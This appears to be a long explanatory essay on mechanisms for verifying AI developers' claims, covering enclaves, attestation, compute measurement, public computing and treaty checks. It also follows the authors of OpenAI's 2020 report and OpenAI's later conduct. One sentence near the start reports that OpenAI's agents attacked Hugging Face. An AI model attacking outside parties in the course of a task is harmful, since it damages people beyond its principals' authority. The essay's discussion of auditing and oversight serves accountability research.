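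Outside auditors seldom get the access that interpretability requires. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed access to the model through an API and to its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), but not to its weights or activations. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not even query the main model involved. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI is an exception. Developers also use interpretability tools themselves, as Anthropic has done in its pre-release audits since 2025.

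### Privacy-preserving machine learning

Companies that train AI on personal data usually promise to protect it, and outsiders usually have to take their word for it. Two techniques can provide better evidence.

In federated learning, the data stay where they are. A company sends its current model to, say, a million phones. Each phone trains the model briefly on its owner's messages and returns only the changes to the weights, which the company combines. But models can memorise parts of their training text, so someone might still extract a private message from the finished model.

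Differential privacy reduces that risk by adding random noise. Brundage and colleagues illustrated it with a survey that uses coin flips. Suppose a researcher asks 10,000 people an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. If the truthful answer is yes for 30% of them, the expected share of yes answers is

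0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40

The researcher can work backwards from 40% to 30%, usually to within about two percentage points. Yet a yes from any one person is weak evidence, because people whose true answer is yes are only three times as likely to say yes as the others (75% versus 25%). Differential privacy limits this ratio. A lower limit protects people better but requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

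The report recommended that developers share tools for privacy-preserving machine learning and measure them against common standards. Google was already using federated learning for its phone keyboard before 2020. In 2025 it published VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, which helps explain why leading developers have not adopted the method for their best models.

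Andrew Trask links the 2020 report, which he co-wrote, to later work on privacy. He leads OpenMined, which develops free privacy tools and has since run a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models without exposing confidential information.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor. Even someone who controls the rest of the computer should be unable to read or change the enclave's contents. iPhones, for instance, keep face-recognition data in one. In 2020 ordinary processors offered enclaves but specialised AI chips did not, so Brundage and colleagues recommended developing security features for AI chips. Such features could support a cloud company's claim that it cannot read its customers' data, or a developer's claim that a model has never left a particular chip.

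NVIDIA has since added enclaves to two generations of its AI chips, and the enclaves slow the chips only slightly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on one chip with and without an enclave. With 64 requests at once, the chip produced 943 tokens a second with the enclave and 971 without it, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%.

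Enclaves could also make audits easier to agree on. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that runs safety tests inside an enclave, so the company's weights and the auditor's test questions both stay secret. The chip then signs the results for publication.

### Which model is answering?

Suppose a company says that it answers all its users only with model M, which an auditor has tested. The company has a motive to cheat by substituting a smaller model, which costs less to run. Users of resellers face a similar risk. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that identified 17 unofficial services claiming to offer companies' official models, and found them in 187 research papers.

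The answers alone are poor evidence. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest company could also recognise common test questions and send only those to M. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word works better, but the checker needs a copy of M, which a company that keeps its weights secret will not supply.

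An enclave allows a different kind of check:

1. The auditor tests M and publishes a hash of its weights and of the software that runs it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code.
2. The company loads the software and weights into the enclave, which calculates their hash again.
3. A user's app sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a message containing that number, the hash and an encryption key, using a secret key from its manufacturer. The random number stops the company from reusing an old message.
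4. The app verifies the signature, compares the hash with the auditor's, and encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it.

Engineers call the signed message a remote attestation. If everything matches, the user has strong evidence that the question is going to an enclave that has loaded M.

This does not prove the whole claim, because each attestation covers only one connection. If a user's app does not check the attestation, the company could still send that user's questions to a cheaper model. Proving that every user gets answers only from the claimed model would require every app to check, or an auditor to account for all the company's traffic.

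The auditor also needs to have read the software carefully, because a program could load M and then forward the question to another model, or add hidden instructions that change M's answers without changing its weights.

Attestation also shifts the user's trust from the company to the chip's manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues point out. The company still physically holds the chip, and in October 2025 researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from recent server processors. Someone with the right key could forge an attestation. Even a genuine attestation shows only which model is running, and the evidence that M is safe is only as good as the auditor's tests.

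Another approach is to check a sample of answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to do this without revealing the weights, assuming that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of queries. If checking a false answer always exposed it, 44 random checks would miss such a company less than 1% of the time (0.9^44). But a company that cheated on one query in 1,000 would pass the same checks about 96% of the time.

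Few AI services offer users any of this. Apple is a partial exception. Since 2024, its devices have sent AI requests only to Apple servers whose software appears in a public log.

### Measuring compute

A company might claim that it has disclosed all its large training runs. An auditor could test this by comparing the declared work with what the company's chips could have done. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, and runs them for 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% of full speed:

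10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the company declared one run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the auditor would ask what the other half of the compute was used for. But the estimated total depends on the 40% utilization figure. At 30% it would be 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^25. That difference is larger than the EU's compute threshold of 10^25, so an auditor with only a rough utilization figure could miss an entire training run above the threshold.

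Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project and report whether others could do the same. They expected this to be difficult because chips calculate at several levels of precision and developers often build on models they trained earlier.

No leading company appears to have published such an account. The closest equivalent comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which in 2025 estimated the environmental impact of creating a family of its own models. The estimate included preliminary experiments, which developers usually leave out and which added about 50% to the impact of the final training runs.

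The law has instead encouraged cruder estimates. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 let developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. That is good enough to tell which side of a threshold most models fall on, but not to detect a hidden project.

### Computing for universities

The last recommendation was for governments to fund much more academic computing, so that researchers with no financial stake could test companies' claims. The main American program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. The NSF, the US government's science funding agency, says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners. OpenAI is one of the partners, according to GovExec (2026).

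*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in September 2026. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, that sum would have lasted about eight hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since the award pays for coordination, a website and training, while NAIRR's partners supply the computing. But in 2023 a federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years.

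Other countries have spent more on hardware. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer, in 2025 and promised another £1 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Canada announced C$2 billion in 2024 to provide computing power to researchers and companies.

More computing power will not necessarily lead to more scrutiny. NAIRR's stated goals include scientific discovery, training, and AI "interpretability, security and trust", but not checking companies' claims. Brundage and colleagues had assumed that AI researchers would mostly continue to publish openly. But OpenAI has not published GPT-5.6's weights or the details of its training, so a university cannot reproduce the model even with enough chips. It can study open-weight models, which are some months behind the best models.

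### From arms control to checking AI agreements

In an appendix, the 2020 report considered whether countries could agree to limit military AI. No higher authority can force a country to keep a treaty, so each country, like each company in the 2019 cooperation paper, needs evidence that the others are complying. Brundage and colleagues thought agreements were more likely to work if the forbidden weapons were clearly defined, if their horror outweighed their military value, if countries could check compliance, and if few countries had to take part. They expected military AI to be hard to define and compliance to be hard to check, because AI has so many uses.

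They were more hopeful about hardware, which they called "uniquely governable, at least in principle", for much the same reasons Sastry and colleagues gave in 2024. The appendix presented this as a starting point for discussion and had no detailed plan.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of the missing detail. Brundage was one of its five authors. The paper looks beyond weapons to any rule about AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Verifying compliance with such a rule means checking that the declared uses of chips follow it and that there are no undeclared uses.

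They proposed six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

The sensor method could be combined with other checks. Suppose a country declares that a data centre spent three months training one model. Inspectors rerun parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They then use power readings to estimate the centre's total computing over that period. If the declared training accounts for only 60% of the total, the country has to explain the rest.

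Only the methods that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues thought states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers solved a long list of problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly calls the technology feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept the intrusion. It also leaves out consumer graphics chips, a gap that will matter more if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on less hardware.

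This research is linked to OpenAI's earlier work, as Baker and colleagues' paper shares an author with the 2020 report and cites the 2019 cooperation paper for the argument that competition discourages safety. But other people were developing the same ideas. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published a detailed scheme for checking large training runs through the chips that perform them.

### How far each proposal got

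| Mechanism | Adoption by December 2026 | What is missing | Documented line to the 2020 report | Independent origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Adopted in leading AI chips | Few AI services offer users attestation | Only for treaty verification, through Brundage | Enclaves in phones and ordinary processors |
| Audit trails | Partial: an EU law whose duty starts in December 2027 | Final standards that are free to read | None known | Flight recorders and industrial safety standards |
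| Interpretability | Partial: much research, and use by some developers | Regular use by outside auditors | None known | An active research field before 2020 |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Partial: some consumer products and small models | Use in training leading models | Trask's work at OpenMined | Research in cryptography and at Google |
| Computing for universities | Partial: public schemes in several countries | Enough computing, and a mandate to check companies' claims | None known | Earlier proposals, including one from Stanford |
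| Detailed compute measurement | None at leading companies | A full public account of one project | Brundage and Sastry's later work on compute governance | Long-standing efforts in computer systems research |

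## Where did the authors go, and did OpenAI follow their advice?

Most of the leading authors had left OpenAI by the end of 2024. Brundage's work on auditing clearly continues the earlier research, while some of the others only changed jobs. OpenAI followed its policy staff's advice about reporting misuse, and it began to give outside assessors access six years after the staff recommended outside audits. But it also opposed a California bill that would have required audits, and some of its researchers left because they felt unable to publish freely.

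### The authors after 2020

Amodei and Clark left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic in 2021, where Askell joined them. The table lists one later policy, institution or piece of work for each main author, with the evidence linking it to their earlier writing.

| Author | Later post | Later work | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | The same people took part, but no document traces the plan to GPT-2 |
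| Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic | A 2021 proposal, with Jess Whittlestone, for governments to measure and monitor AI | The same author and the same concern with informing policymakers |
| Amanda Askell | Anthropic | The character of Claude, Anthropic's model | A career move only, since her subject changed |
| Irene Solaiman | Hugging Face | The scale of release options, from closed to open | Direct: GPT-2 is one of its examples |
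| Helen Toner | OpenAI's board, 2021–2023 | "Decoding Intentions", a paper on judging companies' promises | She had co-written the misuse and verifiable-claims reports |
| Beth Barnes | METR | Company policies that tie safeguards to dangerous abilities | Documented from METR onward, but not from the 2020 report |
| Miles Brundage | AVERI | Standards for auditing AI companies | Direct: the same idea in similar words |

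AVERI took on much of the work that the 2020 report had left to a task force. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with more than 30 other people, according to Fortune (2026), defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims and an evaluation of its practices. It argues for examining the whole company, including its information security and the models it uses only internally. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this shift from examining models to examining organisations, and the weaknesses of the California and New York laws, in the podcast interview *Scaling Laws*.

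Barnes had more influence on company policy than the table suggests. Her team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, helped develop the idea that a company should state in advance which dangerous abilities would require which safeguards. Anthropic thanked the team when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Her influence on this practice is well documented, but the practice was not one of the ten mechanisms in the 2020 report.

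Solaiman kept working on her old subject, but for a company that hosts models for anyone to download.

The others still faced commercial pressure after leaving OpenAI. After Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, TBPN Digest (2026) pointed out that the company had called for federal rules and then weakened its own safeguards when it did not get them. A company's future actions can therefore be only partly predicted from what its founders once wrote.

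### Why Brundage left

Brundage stayed at OpenAI for more than six years, until October 2024. He began as a research scientist, became head of policy research, and ended as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that last role, he advised executives and the board on how well OpenAI and the world were prepared for more capable AI.

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. First, he lacked time for research he thought important, and he could not publish on every subject he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He accepted that some company limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. Second, he wanted to be less biased, and he wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial interest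 in them. Third, he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he thought they needed to do.

His most quoted statement was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added that OpenAI's leadership would probably not dispute this, and that being unready in 2024 was different from being on course to be unready when it mattered. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. The company offered his next organisation money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and would have no right to review the organisation's publications. He had not decided whether to accept, because even support without conditions could make him look dependent.

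OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists went to work under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the other staff moved to various teams. Brundage was also handing some projects to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI readiness, resigned soon after Brundage because she could not see where in the company she could continue that kind of research.

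Campbell later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In Field and Lopatto's (2026) coverage of the trial, Lopatto was scornful of the team and linked its closure to a growing belief that AGI was impossible. But Brundage had used "AGI readiness" as shorthand for managing increasingly capable systems, which has to be done whether or not anyone builds AGI.

Obsolete's *End of an Era* described Brundage as one of the last of OpenAI's old guard of safety and governance staff. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on the GPT-2 and verifiable-claims reports, had resigned in May 2024 and publicly called for more accountability and transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained, an estimate that covers technical researchers as well as policy staff.

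### Where OpenAI did as its staff had advised

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since 2024. Brundage says his teams started the company's external red teaming and drove its first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Both practices continued after he left.

The embedded assessors of November 2026 are the closest match to what the 2020 report recommended. OpenAI's published protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution, the kind of detail that Brundage and colleagues had left for others to work out. But Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He worried that the company was retreating from that pledge.

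### Late and missing system cards

In June 2023 OpenAI answered a US government request for ideas on how to make AI companies accountable. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) put system cards first among the company's existing practices and described publishing them for new systems as a key part of its approach.

In 2025, OpenAI did not always publish a system card when it released a product or model. It launched its research assistant, deep research, on 2 February but published the system card on 25 February, when it extended the product from its most expensive subscription to cheaper ones. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That month, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, when they had once had months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through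 automation.

OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 is reasonable under the White House commitments of 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any already available. It fits less well with OpenAI's comment of that year, which did not limit system cards to such models. In May 2025 the company published a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1, which supplied some of the missing information. The delay over deep research is harder to excuse, because paying customers were using the product before OpenAI published the safety evidence.

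### Europe and California

OpenAI often lobbied for lighter or more uniform rules than its policy papers might suggest. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine published the following year, it argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days. In July 2025 the company said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign a week later.

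OpenAI's view of licensing also changed. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models, and the comment a month later discussed registration and licensing. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required annual audits by outsiders. It was therefore opposing a compulsory version of something its staff had recommended. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of the state and that Congress should set the rules. The two positions were not plainly contradictory, since Brundage and colleagues had not endorsed any bill and a company can support audits while wanting one national law. But Congress had passed no such law, so preferring a federal one in practice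 meant leaving audits voluntary. Anthropic, after winning amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI took a different approach to SB 53, asking Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

OpenAI's safety policy can also be criticized on the basis of the 2019 cooperation paper, which asked companies to keep to an acceptable standard of safety. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including OpenAI, indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds to the existing risk from competitors' models. This approach has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about the last step of the GPT-2 release, because small increases in risk compound. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the last, ten releases would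 multiply the danger by 2.6 (1.1^10).

### The economists

The economic researchers who had once belonged to Brundage's team became the subject of a separate dispute. Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. At least two of the researchers had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, described in his farewell message a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He now works for METR.

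After Cunningham's departure, Kwon wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. Particle.news reported in *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* that OpenAI maintains its economists publish rigorous analysis. The company also brings in academic economists part-time to lead their own work, through a programme described on its research collaborators page.

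The accusation that OpenAI held back economic findings rests mainly on anonymous sources and one message, and nobody has published a suppressed study. Under the 2018 misuse report's advice, a laboratory could withhold research only if it published its reasons. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, but not for any economic findings it may have held back.

### "Decoding Intentions"

Toner's best-known paper after joining the board dealt with the same difficulty as the 2020 report, how to tell whether a promise is sincere. She wrote CSET's *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, and they published it in October 2023. Its central idea, the costly signal, comes from the study of international relations. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, in money, votes or reputation, if it fails to keep its word. CSET lists four kinds:

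- **Tying hands:** a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** money spent at the start, for instance on test facilities.
- **Installment costs:** a price paid over time, such as continuing to let others verify how a data centre uses its chips.
- **Reducible costs:** an early expense that the sender may later recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

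Cost matters because it discourages careless companies from imitating careful ones. Suppose that half of all AI companies are careful, and that 80% of careful companies would delay a profitable product for safety, but only 20% of careless ones would. Seeing a company delay should then raise an observer's estimate of the probability that it is careful from 50% to 80%. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would issue a statement about safety, seeing a statement should raise the estimate only to about 51%.

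Toner and her co-authors compared a signal from OpenAI with one from Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed system card with GPT-4. They thought it was useful to researchers but less successful as a broader sign of commitment to safety, because the rush that followed ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back Claude until a competitor released something similar. They classed this as an installment cost, since the company gave up revenue it might have earned in the meantime.

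The comparison is fair about the system card but gives Anthropic too much credit. Outsiders could not know how much revenue Anthropic had lost through the delay, or whether Claude had been ready to sell, so the delay was a weaker signal than the theory requires.

### The paper and the board

According to a New York Times account summarised by Futurism, Altman reprimanded Toner in an email and wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner had written it as a researcher at CSET, not for OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had thought the paper close to inappropriate for a board member and had at one point supported removing her.

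Altman's response to the article damaged him more than the article had damaged OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays the New Yorker's account that he spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner and misrepresented some of them as being in favour, which they discovered when they compared what he had told them. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the court heard that he had told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to resign, and that this director denied saying so.

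The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the paper was not the main reason. Sutskever had thought about removing him for at least a year, and the directors were already seriously discussing it when the argument over the paper began. The dispute gave them a fresh example of conduct they already distrusted. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", not any one action, had led to the decision (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She has also said that the press exaggerated the paper's part.

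Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the paper.

### Marketing or a standard?

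Marcus accused OpenAI and then Anthropic of frightening the public to sell products, and critics can make the same charge against company policy research in general. Investors who read a company's paper on the dangers of powerful AI also learn that the company is building powerful AI. The paper makes the company look responsible to officials deciding whom to consult. The company also chooses what to publish, as the economists complained. Brundage conceded much of this when he said he had probably been biased.

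By Toner's test, the five works were mostly weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by publishing "AI and compute", and the 2020 report recommended audits without committing OpenAI to accept any. GPT-2 is the main exception, because OpenAI lost the goodwill of many researchers by withholding it, though the decision also brought publicity.

But a standard can be useful whatever its authors' motives. Of the 59 people who signed the 2020 report, 49 did not work at OpenAI and had little reason to advertise it. Toner and her co-authors could criticise OpenAI in detail partly because it had published a system card to compare with its conduct. Because Altman had said publicly what the embedded assessments would include, NPR and Mowshowitz could show that the assessments fell short. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos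 Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Critics can dispute each test result in that card, even if Marcus might call it an advertisement.

The marketing charge is therefore strongest against what companies leave out. Critics could complain about GPT-4.1 because they knew from OpenAI's earlier system cards what to expect. They have no similar basis for comparison when a study is never published, so Brundage's and Cunningham's complaints about publishing are more serious than a complaint that any one document was late.
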